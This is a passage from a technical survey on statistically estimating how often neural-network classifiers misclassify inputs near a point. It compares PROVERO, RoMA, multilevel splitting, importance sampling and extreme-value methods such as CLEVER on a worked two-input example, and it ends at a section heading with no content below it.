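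Baluta and colleagues ran PROVERO on 38 image classifiers, the largest with about 50 million hidden units. On the smaller classifiers, with θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, it used an average of 80,424 samples per image, 687 times fewer than fixed-size estimation. It reached an answer in over 95% of the cases that ERAN, a verifier of the time, had not resolved.

The comparison overstates PROVERO's advantage, because the fixed-size method it beats uses more draws than necessary. With those settings, a "yes" excludes only values of λ_i above 0.0011. About 4,200 error-free draws exclude the same values at 99% confidence, although this rule would fail a third of the cells whose λ_i is exactly 0.0001. An exact binomial calculation shows that a fixed sample of 10,600 draws, with up to four errors allowed, meets both of PROVERO's guarantees. *ProCerDCL* (2026), which tests networks after a compiler has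 optimised them, reports that PROVERO needed 3.6 to 4.2 times as many draws as its own test, though the two tests give somewhat different guarantees.

Early stopping saves the most draws in cells with a high misclassification probability. With c = 0.15, an error occurs about once in 16 draws, so a few dozen draws are enough to rule out a λ_i of 0.0001. In cells with a low misclassification probability, a test with a 5% error probability needs at least 29,956 draws to confirm that λ_i is below 0.0001, because a shorter run without errors has more than a 5% chance of occurring when λ_i equals 0.0001.

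### RoMA and the normal curve

Going below that floor requires an assumption. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) assumes that the network's scores follow a normal distribution, after a transformation if necessary.

1. Draw random inputs around an image (1,000 in their main experiments) and record the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong class on each.
2. Check the recorded values with the Anderson–Darling test, which measures how far data depart from a normal distribution.
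3. If they fail, apply the Box–Cox transformation, which raises every value to a power chosen to make the distribution look more normal, and test again. If they fail a second time, report no result.
4. If they pass, compute the mean and standard deviation and read the probability of exceeding a chosen confidence off the normal curve.

In one example, the recorded confidences averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059, which gives an estimated chance of about 4% that a confidence exceeds 0.6.

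Levy and Katz count only errors made with at least 60% confidence, arguing that a system can warn its operator about the others. Their result is therefore lower than the λ_i needed for a reliability sum whenever the network also makes errors with lower confidence. The sum also needs a figure for every cell, and the method does not always produce one. Only 1,282 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images gave normally distributed values without the transformation. With it, the method produced a result for 82% of cases in one experiment and 90% in another.

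The larger worry is that the assumed curve may be wrong in the tail. If a sample of 1,000 contains no errors, it supports a 95% upper bound of 0.003 on the misclassification probability. Any smaller figure comes from the assumed curve, which the Anderson–Darling test can check only where there are data. In the example cell, an error occurs when |x1 − x2| exceeds c, so one can fit a normal curve to |x1 − x2|, or to its square root, and compare the fitted tail with the true one.

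| c | True λ_i | Normal curve fitted to \|x1 − x2\| | Normal curve fitted to its square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.0000004 | 0.0009 |
| 0.15 | 0.0625 | 0.039 | 0.066 |
| 0.1998 | 0.000001 | 0.0024 | 0.018 |

The square root gives a good estimate for common errors, but its estimate for rare ones is about 17,500 times too high. This overestimate is on the safe side, and it occurs because |x1 − x2| cannot exceed 0.2, while a normal distribution has no upper limit. A distribution with a heavier tail than the normal would lead to an underestimate. With 1,000 draws, the Anderson–Darling test would almost certainly reject both fits, and RoMA would correctly return no estimate. The test would not detect departures from normality that begin further out in the tail.

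The published checks of RoMA's accuracy cover only cases where errors are common. In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) compared RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that splits the input space until the network classifies each piece entirely correctly or entirely incorrectly. Exact Count finished on six small networks, and RoMA came within one percentage point on all of them. The true error rates ran from 10.6% to 95.35%, where an error of one percentage point is tolerable, but the same error would be 100 times a true rate of 0.0001. Levy and colleagues also tested RoMA on language models that judge whether a film review is positive. When they introduced typing errors, the scores failed the normality test even after transformation. The estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of an exhaustive count, at error rates of about 5% to 6%.

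*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) nevertheless proposes RoMA as a tool for regulators. Its worked example is certifying an automatic braking system to one failure in a billion hours, but it only describes the procedure and reports no measurements. For results across many images, it relies on *gRoMA* (2023), an extension that averages RoMA's scores over a representative sample of images from one class and adds an error margin. Levy and Perl calculate this margin with Hoeffding's inequality, and a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence would require about 2 × 10^18 images. They acknowledge that RoMA's guarantee fails if its normality assumption does not hold, and that random sampling can miss a narrow region of errors, so an unsafe system could be certified.

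### Inputs that do not follow the sampled distribution

All of these methods estimate λ_i under the distribution the assessor samples from, which is usually uniform, and the estimate may change a great deal under a different distribution.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this on 229 trained networks in *PRBench*. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 97.64% of inputs with uniform noise of up to 0.03 per pixel, counting only images that it classified correctly without noise. Its accuracy under attack was 0%. Accuracy also depended on the shape of the noise. At a noise level of 0.1, it was 61.65% with uniform noise and 44.2% with Gaussian noise. A network trained on adversarial examples was less sensitive to the shape, with 96.59% and 94.5%, but its accuracy under the strongest attack was still only about 46%.

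Uniform sampling can help to rank images by how easy they are to attack, but it does not give the error rate under attack. For each image, Baluta and colleagues used PROVERO to estimate the largest perturbation at which errors were still rarer than about one in a thousand. Across images, this correlated at 0.86 on average with the smallest perturbation that a standard attack needed. *ProCerDCL* reports correlations between 0.58 and 0.83 for a similar comparison.

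A few hostile inputs can make the error probability much higher than the figure for uniformly distributed inputs. With c = 0.1998, an attacker who knows the network can cause an error every time by choosing the corner of the cell. If one input in 10,000 comes from such an attacker, the cell's error probability rises from 0.000001 to about 0.0001.

Natural variation can also differ from uniform noise, which changes every pixel independently and looks like static. A change in lighting brightens or darkens most pixels together. The chance that a uniform draw brightens all 784 pixels of an MNIST image is 2^−784, so random sampling can't feasibly test that case.

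If the real density within the cell is nowhere more than r times the uniform density, the real λ_i is at most r times its value under the uniform density, so an assessor can multiply the bound by r. With two inputs, r may be small enough for the bound to remain useful. With 784 independent pixels, r can reach about 2,400 even if each pixel's density exceeds the uniform density by at most 1%.

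## Multilevel splitting for rare misclassifications

When λ_i is one in a million, simple Monte Carlo uses almost all its forward passes on inputs that the network classifies correctly. It does not use their margins, although an input with a margin of 0.001 is much closer to an error than one with a margin of 0.1. *Multilevel splitting* uses the margins to concentrate later samples near errors. Kahn and Harris published the idea in 1951 for particle transmission problems, and Webb and colleagues adapted it to neural networks.

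The method writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. For a decreasing series of margins m1, m2 and so on down to zero,

λ_i = P(margin ≤ m1) × P(margin ≤ m2, given margin ≤ m1) × … × P(margin ≤ 0, given the margin before it).

A few thousand points are enough to estimate a factor of about 0.1. The hard part is obtaining points that already meet each condition.

### The algorithm step by step

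1. Draw N random inputs from the cell and compute the margin of each.
2. Rank them and set the level at the margin that separates the lowest tenth from the rest. If that margin is negative, set the level at zero.
3. Record the share of points at or below the level, which is a tenth except at the last level.
4. Discard the other points and refill the set to N by copying the survivors at random.
5. Move every point by M small random steps, without letting its margin rise above the level.
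6. Compute the new ranking and repeat until the level reaches zero. The product of the recorded shares is the estimate of λ_i.

The moves are necessary because ten copies of one input contain no more information than the original. They follow the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which proposes a step and then accepts or rejects it so that the points keep the intended distribution. For uniform inputs, a point moves to the proposed input if that input lies inside the cell and has a margin at or below the level. Otherwise, the point stays where it is. A step from A to B is as likely as a step from B to A, so points that were spread uniformly over the permitted region remain so. Webb and colleagues shorten the steps when too many are rejected and lengthen them slightly when too many are accepted, aiming for an acceptance rate of about 23%.

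The run ends with a set of misclassified inputs, so any estimate above zero comes with counterexamples.

### Six levels in the example cell

With c = 0.1998, the margin is 0.1998 − |x1 − x2|. The share of the cell where |x1 − x2| exceeds t is (1 − t/0.2)². Setting this share to 0.1, 0.01 and so on gives the levels that a very large set of points would produce.

| Level | \|x1 − x2\| at least | Margin at most | Short side of each triangle | Share of the cell |
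|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1368 | 0.0630 | 0.0632 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.0198 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.1937 | 0.0061 | 0.0063 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.198 | 0.0018 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.1994 | 0.0004 | 0.0006 | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 0.1998 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.000001 |

Six factors of 0.1 multiply to one in a million, the exact value. In a real run the levels vary a little, and a seventh level may be needed to cover the last few per cent.

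The permitted region consists of two triangles in opposite corners. Once they are small, a short step cannot cross from one to the other, so every point stays in the corner where it started. This is harmless here because the two corners are identical.

### The cost of a run

In their main experiments, Webb and colleagues used 10,000 points and 1,000 moves per point. Every move takes a forward pass, so one round of moves takes about 10 million. The six levels of the example need five rounds between them, or 50 million passes. (As printed, the algorithm also moves the points after the last level, which improves the set of counterexamples but not the estimate.)

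At a probability of one in a million, simple Monte Carlo needs 100 million passes for a precision of 10%, so the saving from splitting is modest. A fair comparison must also account for the precision of splitting. If the moved points behaved like independent draws, each level would add 9/N to the relative variance. With 10,000 points and six levels, the standard deviation would then be 7% of λ_i. The table compares the two methods at equal precision.

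| λ_i | Passes, splitting | Standard deviation | Passes, simple Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 20 million | 5% | 370,000 |
| One in a million | 50 million | 7% | 190 million |
| One in a billion | 80 million | 9% | 120 billion |
| One in a trillion | 110 million | 10% | 93 trillion |

At these settings, splitting takes less computation than direct sampling once the misclassification probability falls below a threshold somewhere between one in 100,000 and one in a million. Splitting would be a waste of effort for the cell with c = 0.15, where λ_i is 0.0625.

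Dong and colleagues, who used splitting for their image cells, calculate the number of passes as the number of points times the number of levels, which leaves out the moves. For an error probability of one in a million and 10,000 points, their formula gives 60,000 passes, about a thousandth of the number needed at the settings above.

### Stopping when there may be no error

In the cell with c = 0.3, the margin never falls below 0.1, so the level would never reach zero. The points would gather in the corners, and the estimate would keep shrinking tenfold at each level. Webb and colleagues therefore set a threshold, P_min. The estimate can only fall during a run, so the algorithm stops and returns zero once the estimate drops below P_min.

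One experiment used a P_min of e^−250, or about 10^−109. Reaching that takes 109 levels and about a billion passes. It may be impossible in a cell with only two input variables, because computers usually store each variable to about seven digits, which leaves roughly 25 trillion distinct inputs in the example cell. The sample points would pile up on the two corners with tied margins, and the estimate would stop falling long before it reached P_min. An assessor who needs λ_i for a reliability sum can choose a much higher P_min. With P_min at one in a billion, the run ends after ten levels and about 90 million passes.

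The returned zero is not a proof, or even a confidence bound at P_min, because only the first 10,000 points are independent draws from the cell. If none of them is an error, they support a 95% upper bound of 0.0003 on the misclassification probability. Any smaller figure depends on how well the moves explored the cell.

### Collision detection, images and certificates

The best test of the method is on a network small enough for exact verification. Webb and colleagues used one with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide, and tested 500 properties, of which earlier work had shown 172 to be violated and 328 to hold. Splitting found a counterexample for each of the 172 and returned zero for all 328. Simple Monte Carlo with 10 billion samples also returned zero for the 328, but it missed eight of the violated properties. For properties violated often enough for simple Monte Carlo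 to measure, the two estimates agreed closely.

A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for simple Monte Carlo. Much of that gap exists because simple Monte Carlo drew 10 billion samples for every property, including those where a few thousand would have been enough.

Using 1,000 or 100,000 points instead of 10,000 made no visible difference. Keeping a quarter or a half of the points at each level, rather than a tenth, lowers the variance in theory, but in practice it biased the estimates for rare violations and made the number of moves matter much more.

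Exact answers were not available for images, so the only check was simple Monte Carlo on errors common enough for it to find.

| Images | Network | Points | Simple Monte Carlo | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Two hidden layers of 256 neurons | 10,000 | 5 billion samples, about 20 minutes | A few minutes |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | DenseNet, about 2 million weights | 300 | 5 million samples, about an hour | 5 to 15 minutes |

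The estimates agreed wherever both methods produced one. On MNIST, 250 moves gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10, which has about four times as many inputs, needed more. For CIFAR-100, only 300 points fitted into memory at once. By the variance formula above, 300 points give a relative standard deviation of about 40% for a probability of one in a million, which is tolerable if only the order of magnitude matters.

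In their last experiment, Webb and colleagues trained an MNIST network for 100 rounds with a method by Wong and Kolter (2018), which makes a network more robust and can certify that no error exists near an image. Throughout training, they estimated the error probability on 50 test images for pixel changes of up to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The network was already mostly robust to changes of 0.1 before this training. Training improved its robustness to changes of 0.2, but robustness to changes of 0.3 began to decline after about 20 rounds.

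Webb and colleagues then compared the share of images that Wong and Kolter's method certified as robust with the share for which splitting returned zero. The certified share is a lower bound on the truly robust share, because the method certifies only images that it can prove robust. The share from splitting is an upper bound, even if the moves explore the cell badly, because every image it excludes has an actual counterexample. Webb and colleagues also interpret a zero as meaning that errors around the image are rarer than P_min, but this requires the moves to explore the cell well. Wong and Kolter's method ran out of memory for changes of 0.2 and 0.3, and for changes of 0.1 before round 32, but splitting did not.

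### Too few moves make the estimate too low

Webb and colleagues cite a proof that splitting is unbiased if the points at each level are perfect draws from the permitted region and the margin has a continuous distribution. In practice the draws are imperfect, because the points start as copies of a few survivors and may not move far enough to become independent.

Suppose the margin falls gently towards two corners of a cell without reaching zero, and all the errors lie far from both corners. They occupy a narrow, steep-sided pit that covers a millionth of the cell's area. The first 10,000 draws have a 1% chance of hitting the pit. If they miss it, the points gather in the corners, and a short step towards the pit fails because the margin rises on the way. Most runs would estimate the misclassification probability as zero. A complete verifier with enough time would find the pit.

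The estimate therefore tends to be too low, which is the unsafe direction. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, describe underestimation as a well-known feature of rare-event sampling. Most runs underestimate the probability, but an occasional run finds a large error region early and greatly overestimates it, so the average over many runs may still be right.

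They measured the effect on an MNIST image with noise of up to 0.15 per pixel. No exact value was available, so they took the reference value from a long run of their own sampler, though all the methods converged on it. Webb and colleagues' sampler gave error probabilities that were far too low with few moves, and it approached the reference only with at least 500 moves per level. On a photograph from ImageNet, it returned zero for the network ResNet18 even with many points and moves, while the other samplers found a positive probability.

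An assessor can repeat the run with twice as many moves. If the estimate rises, the first run was too short, but if it doesn't, both runs may still have missed the same region.

### Removing one point at a time

A reliability claim needs an upper bound on the misclassification probability, which a product of shares does not provide. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) obtains one by changing how the points advance. Its algorithm removes only the point with the highest margin, replaces it with a copy of another point, and moves that copy t times while keeping its margin at or below that of the removed point.

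If the replacements were independent draws, the number of removals before all N points are errors would follow a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/λ_i). The assessor can therefore set in advance how many removals, without all N points becoming errors, are enough to conclude that λ_i is below a chosen limit. With two points, a limit of 10^−10 and 99% confidence, 64 removals are enough. At 40 moves each, they require 2,560 forward passes, while simple Monte Carlo would need 46 billion error-free draws.

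Tit and colleagues estimate their saving over Webb and colleagues at four orders of magnitude. Nearly all of it comes from using two points instead of a thousand or more and about 50 moves instead of 1,000. With the same number of moves, removing one point at a time reduces the passes needed for a given precision by a factor of only about 1.7. The relative variance of the estimate is ln(1/λ_i)/N, which Bousquet (2024) describes in *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* as the best that splitting can achieve. He adds that the moves can greatly increase the number of evaluations.

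Two points are enough for the test but not for an estimate. With c = 0.1998, the typical estimate from two points would be about 5 × 10^−9, roughly 200 times too low, although the average over many runs is correct. With 100 points, the Poisson distribution gives a typical 95% upper bound of about 1.8 × 10^−6. Using 100 points would take 55,000 passes at 40 moves per replacement, or 1.4 million passes at 1,000 moves per replacement.

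The guarantee holds only in the limit of many moves, and one of the paper's experiments shows that this matters. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that steer unmanned aircraft away from collisions, and testing five properties of each network gives 225 cases. The test passed all 107 cases that the complete verifier ERAN had proved and gave an answer in the six that ERAN had left open. But it also passed 9 of the 112 cases that ERAN had rejected, and it gave the same decisions in ten repeated runs.

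Tit and colleagues blame their limit of 10^−50, which they say was too high. With five inputs, a cube-shaped error region that small would be a ten-billionth of the box's width in each direction. It seems more likely that the two points got stuck in a part of the box without errors.

On MNIST, the incomplete verifier DeepPoly proved 82% of cases for pixel changes of up to 0.015, while the test passed 99%. For changes of up to 0.1, the figures were 22% and 85%, so most cases had neither a proof nor a known error. On ImageNet networks, with a limit of 10^−15, the test took 1,000 to 1,600 passes through the network and 14 to 34 seconds per image.

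### Moves that follow the gradient

Random steps are inefficient because most directions in a space with hundreds of inputs do little to lower the margin. Computing the gradient, the direction in which the margin changes fastest, takes about as much computation as one more pass through the network. In their 2023 paper, Tit and colleagues use the gradient to guide the moves, then accept or reject each move in a way that keeps the distribution correct.

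A hard cutoff treats every input below the level alike, so a gradient is of little help. The algorithm therefore replaces the levels with a smooth weight, e^(−βV), where V is the margin if it is positive and zero for an error. At β = 0 every input has weight 1. As β rises, inputs with large margins lose weight until only errors count. The average weight over the cell thus falls from 1 to λ_i, and the algorithm uses the current points to estimate the drop from one value of β to the next.

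On the MNIST image, this method needed 10 moves per stage, while the sampler of Webb and colleagues needed 500. This method's results also varied less between runs. On a linear test problem with a known answer, its advantage was small when the probability was one in a million and large when it was one in a trillion. The evidence for large networks is thin because the method was tested on only one image for each of two ImageNet networks. The method also has a setting for how quickly β rises, and its designers recommend tuning this setting separately for each type of network.

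### Importance sampling

Importance sampling also finds rare errors, by drawing more samples where errors are likely and giving each one less weight. If p is the real density in the cell and q is the sampling density, λ_i is the average, over draws from q, of a quantity that equals p/q for an error and 0 for a correct answer. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) gives this standard formula and identifies the choice of q as the key design problem.

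For the example cell with c = 0.1998, a good q is easy to find. It draws only from two squares of side 0.002, one in each corner that contains errors. On average, one draw in 200 is then an error, with weight 0.0002, so the misclassification probability is 0.0002/200, exactly one in a million. Estimating it to a precision of 10% takes 20,000 passes instead of 100 million.

If the assessor knows of only one corner and samples only there, the estimate settles at 0.0000005, half the true value, with a small variance and no sign that anything is missing. Sending a tenth of the draws to the whole cell makes the method correct on average but hardly helps in practice. With 20,000 draws in total, the chance of hitting the errors in the other corner is about 0.1%, and a single hit would raise the estimate to about 500 times the true value.

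*Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem with optimisation, for inputs that follow a normal distribution. A solver finds the most likely input that triggers the rare event, excludes the half-space beyond it, and repeats the search in the remaining space until no such input is left. The sampler then draws from normal distributions centred on all the inputs found. For piecewise-linear networks, such as ReLU networks, Bai and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows far more slowly than 1/λ_i as errors become rarer.

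The method's drawback is that its last search must prove that the remaining region contains no errors, which is the same task as verification and has the same worst case. The method also doesn't apply directly to a uniform cell, where all inputs are equally likely.

An attack can find the important regions with less computation. Tit and Furon (2024) report accurate estimates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*. They acknowledge that the method depends on the attack succeeding and cannot handle inputs as large as ImageNet photographs. Webb and colleagues had rejected importance sampling because it scales badly with the number of inputs. The results on CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 inputs per image, suggest that good guidance lets importance sampling handle more inputs, although a limit remains.

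Research on self-driving cars has the same difficulty with missed regions. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) uses a neural network to choose the sampling density and reports needing 43 times fewer samples than simple Monte Carlo. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black Box Systems* warns that such samplers can dangerously underestimate the probability without any diagnostic revealing it, and therefore estimates bounds on the probability instead. An upper bound that is not too loose is enough for a reliability sum, although the 2022 paper considers it a drawback when a method gives only an upper bound.

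### Cheap substitutes for an expensive function

Engineers often estimate the probability of rare failures with a surrogate, a fast approximation of a slow simulation. A surrogate is usually unnecessary for a classifier alone, because a forward pass is fast, but not for a classifier inside a simulated vehicle. *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (2026), which deals with physical simulations, splits the error of such an estimate into sampling error and error from inputs for which the surrogate wrongly predicts success or failure. Running the surrogate on more samples reduces only the sampling error.

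Bousquet argues that certification needs an upper bound that holds for a finite number of evaluations and is ideally within a factor of ten of the true probability. After reviewing the available methods, he concludes that suitable guarantees are still hard to obtain with surrogates.

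## Extreme-value estimates of the nearest error and of its probability

An *extreme-value estimator* fits a standard curve to the most extreme values in an ordinary random sample and extends the curve beyond them. The sample need not contain any errors, whereas multilevel splitting and importance sampling have to reach misclassified inputs before they can estimate how common those are. Researchers have used extreme-value estimators on neural networks to estimate the distance from an input to the nearest error and the probability of a failure.

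### Two limit theorems

Suppose someone draws 1,000 values from a distribution, keeps the largest, and repeats this many times. By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if the distribution of these maxima, after shifting and rescaling, approaches a fixed shape as the batches grow, that shape belongs to one of three families. Distributions in the reverse Weibull family have an upper limit, called the endpoint. The Gumbel family typically arises from tails that fall off roughly exponentially, and the Fréchet family from heavy tails, in which very large values are relatively common.

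The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem covers all values above a high threshold instead of only the maxima. Under similar conditions, the amount y by which a value exceeds the threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(exceedance > y) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets how quickly the tail falls, and the shape ξ sets its type. If ξ is negative, the tail ends at a distance σ/|ξ| above the threshold. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ), and if ξ is positive, the tail is heavy.

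Both theorems describe limits. They give no batch size or threshold that is high enough for a particular network.

### CLEVER and the distance to the nearest error

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used the first theorem in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* to build a robustness score called CLEVER. A function's *local Lipschitz constant* is its steepest slope in a region. Dividing the margin at an input by the margin's true local Lipschitz constant gives a proved lower bound on the distance to the nearest error. For example, if the margin is 0.2 and cannot fall by more than 2 per unit of distance anywhere nearby, there is no error within a distance of 0.1. The true constant is hard to find, so CLEVER estimates it.

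1. Choose a correctly classified input, a rival class and a search radius R. Let g be the score of the correct class minus the score of the rival.
2. Draw 1,024 random points within R of the input and compute the size of the gradient of g at each.
3. Keep the largest of the 1,024 sizes, and repeat for 500 batches.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima. Its endpoint is the estimate of the steepest slope.
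5. Divide g at the original input by this endpoint, and cap the result at R.
6. Repeat for every rival class and take the smallest distance.

In the example cell, suppose the starting input is the centre, where the margin is c, and distance is the larger of the two coordinate changes. The size of the gradient is then the sum of the absolute values of its components, which is 2 everywhere off the diagonal because x1 and x2 each change the margin at a rate of 1. Every batch maximum is therefore 2, so there is no curve to fit, and the distance to the nearest error is c/2.

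| c | Estimated distance, with R = 0.1 | True distance | λ_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 (the cap) | 0.15, outside the cell | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.0625 |
| 0.1998 | 0.0999 | 0.0999 | 0.000001 |

Between c = 0.15 and c = 0.1998, the distance grows by a third, while λ_i falls by a factor of 62,500. An estimate of the distance must also be extremely accurate to show whether the last cell contains an error. If the estimated slope were 1.998 instead of 2, the estimated distance would be 0.1, the half-width of the cell, and the cell would appear free of errors.

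Webb and colleagues pointed out that the distance to the nearest error is a poor measure of how common errors are. They also objected that CLEVER needs a gradient for each class at every sampled point and produces no counterexamples.

### How good the fit is

Weng and colleagues tested the fitted distributions on 11 networks with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between a sample and a curve. At the 5% level, the test accepted 93% to 100% of the fits, depending on the network, and all or nearly all of them for most networks. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test was probably too lenient when applied to curves fitted to the same data. A properly calibrated test should reject about 5% of even perfect fits. Like RoMA's normality test, it also cannot check the curve beyond the data, where the endpoint lies.

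Extreme-value fits can also fail on ReLU networks. Weng and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the size of the gradient takes only finitely many values. If the largest value occurs on a region with nonzero volume, the maxima of very large batches all equal that value, and none of the three extreme-value families applies. A large network may have so many values that the sample looks smooth, but the regions where the function is steepest may then be too small for 512,000 random points to hit. Missing them makes the estimated maximum slope too low and the estimated distance to the nearest error too long.

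An attack provides a partial check, because a valid lower bound cannot exceed the distance to a known error. In Euclidean distance, CLEVER exceeded the distance found by attack on up to 4% of ImageNet images for two networks and on 15% to 25% for a third, Inception-v3. It never did so when distance was measured as the largest change in any pixel, which is the natural measure for a box-shaped cell. The scores under that measure were conservative. For ResNet-50 and a random rival class, the average score was 0.002, while the best attack required a change of 0.012.

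Running 500 batches would take about 24 minutes per image for the small network MobileNet and 74 minutes for Inception-v3 on one graphics card of the time. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave a reasonably accurate score.

### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows that CLEVER can fail completely. Its example adds a staircase function in front of a network to round every pixel to one of 255 levels. This barely changes the network's behavior, but makes its output flat between the steps. Randomly sampled gradients are then all zero, so CLEVER treats the network as constant and therefore perfectly robust.

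The score can be badly wrong, as in the example cell with c = 0.15. With both inputs rounded up to the next multiple of 1/255, the network still misclassifies 6.0% of the cell. But every sampled gradient is zero, so the score goes to its cap of 0.1, which implies that the cell contains no errors. A few dozen random forward passes would probably have found an error.

Weng and colleagues had restricted CLEVER to functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase function lacks because it jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with steep ramps so that the function meets the condition. If the ramps are narrow enough, the chance of sampling a non-zero gradient becomes arbitrarily small. Rounding inside a computer can unintentionally have a similar effect, for instance when a sigmoid unit saturates and its computed gradient becomes exactly zero. CLEVER does not detect when this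 happens, and Goodfellow cautions that its estimate of a bound is not itself a bound.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that they intend CLEVER for designers who can see inside their own network. Such a designer knows about the staircase and can use backward pass differentiable approximation, which computes gradients as if the staircase were absent. Weng, Zhang and colleagues also take gradients of the raw scores, before the final function, which turns scores into probabilities and often saturates.

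The paper tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network, after adding either a reduction to 3 bits per colour or JPEG compression. For the runner-up class, the average score was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 with reduced colours and 0.115 with compression, so hiding the gradient no longer raised the score. The paper introduced a second version of CLEVER, for networks built from smooth functions, that uses curvature as well as slope. On a small CIFAR-10 network, its average score for the runner-up class was 0.026, compared with 0.024 for the original.

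The reply deals with a known transformation at the input, so it does not help a user who is unaware that gradients vanish somewhere inside the network, which was Goodfellow's point about silent failure. The corrected score also does not describe the deployed network exactly, because the substituted gradient ignores the fact that a tiny change across a step can shift a pixel by a whole level. Whichever gradient is used, the fitted endpoint is an estimate rather than a proof, which *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) classifies as a soundness problem. A more recent review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), still presents CLEVER as the extreme-value method for estimating local Lipschitz constants.

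A proved distance requires a proved upper bound on the slope. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) computes the exact constant with an optimisation program that can take exponential time but gives a valid upper bound whenever it is stopped. The paper also proves, under a standard assumption about the hardness of 3-SAT, that no fast deterministic algorithm can approximate the constant well on every ReLU network. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) obtains proved bounds with interval arithmetic. A proved distance gives an error-free box inside the cell, so it bounds λ_i no better than a verified box of the same size.

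### From a fitted tail to λ_i

The second theorem lets the assessor estimate the misclassification probability directly, by sampling the cell, fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the lowest margins and calculating from the fit the probability that the margin falls below zero.

In the example cell, an error occurs when |x1 − x2| exceeds c, so the upper tail of |x1 − x2| is the one to fit. Take 0.18 as the threshold, which 1% of inputs exceed. Beyond it, the probability of exceeding the threshold by more than y is (1 − y/0.02)². This is exactly a generalized Pareto distribution with shape −0.5 and scale 0.01, and its endpoint is 0.2. For c = 0.1998, y is 0.0198 and

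λ_i = 0.01 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.0198/0.01)² = 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001.

This is the correct value, but an assessor has to estimate the shape from data. The table shows the effect of a wrong shape when the scale stays at 0.01.

| Fitted shape | Fitted endpoint | Estimate of λ_i for c = 0.1998 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | 0.2050 | 0.0002 |
| −0.45 | 0.2022 | 0.00007 |
| −0.49 | 0.2004 | 0.000008 |
| −0.50 | 0.2000 | 0.000001 |
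| −0.55 | 0.1982 | 0 |

A sample of 10,000 inputs has about 100 values above the threshold, so the fitted shape has a standard error of roughly 0.05. Shapes of −0.45 and −0.55 are therefore both ordinary results, but the first gives a misclassification probability 70 times too high and the second implies that the cell contains no errors.

In a real fit the scale also varies. Its error tends to offset the error in the shape, because the data determine the endpoint better than they determine either parameter. The endpoint is still uncertain by about 0.001, five times the gap of 0.0002 between c and the true endpoint. With the shape at −0.5, an endpoint of 0.201 gives a λ_i of 0.00003, and an endpoint of 0.199 gives zero. Reducing the uncertainty to 0.0001 would take roughly half a million draws, and with a million, simple Monte Carlo starts to find errors without the fit.

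This problem is likely when inputs are bounded, because a continuous margin on a closed, bounded cell has a minimum, and its tail must end there. In a cell with few input dimensions, rare errors usually have margins very close to that minimum. The estimate then depends on whether the fitted endpoint is just above or just below zero. This amounts to deciding whether the cell contains any error, which is what the verifier is used to check.

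A verifier can sometimes determine the endpoint. In the example cell, CROWN finds the exact lowest margin, which fixes the endpoint at 0.2. Only the shape is then left to estimate, and shape values of −0.45 and −0.55 give estimates of λ_i of 0.0000004 and 0.000002, both within a factor of three of the true value. The minimum has to be exact or nearly exact, because a loose lower bound would put the endpoint too far out and make the estimate of λ_i too high.

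The endpoint matters less in cells with hundreds of inputs. If the margin of an MNIST image were a linear function of its 784 pixels, all with equal influence, its lowest value would lie about 48 standard deviations below the mean, while an event with a probability of one in a million would lie fewer than five below it. The risk in such cells is that the margin's distribution departs from the fitted curve somewhere between the sampled values and zero.

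Unlike counting errors, tail fitting can distinguish between two cells when neither sample contains an error. With 10,000 margins, it clearly separates the cell with c = 0.3 from one with c = 0.1998, because the fitted endpoint for c = 0.3 would have to be wrong by 0.1 before the estimated error probability rose above zero. However, an estimate of zero is not a proof, because a sample that missed a region of errors where the margin drops steeply would give the same fit.

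### Tests on neural networks

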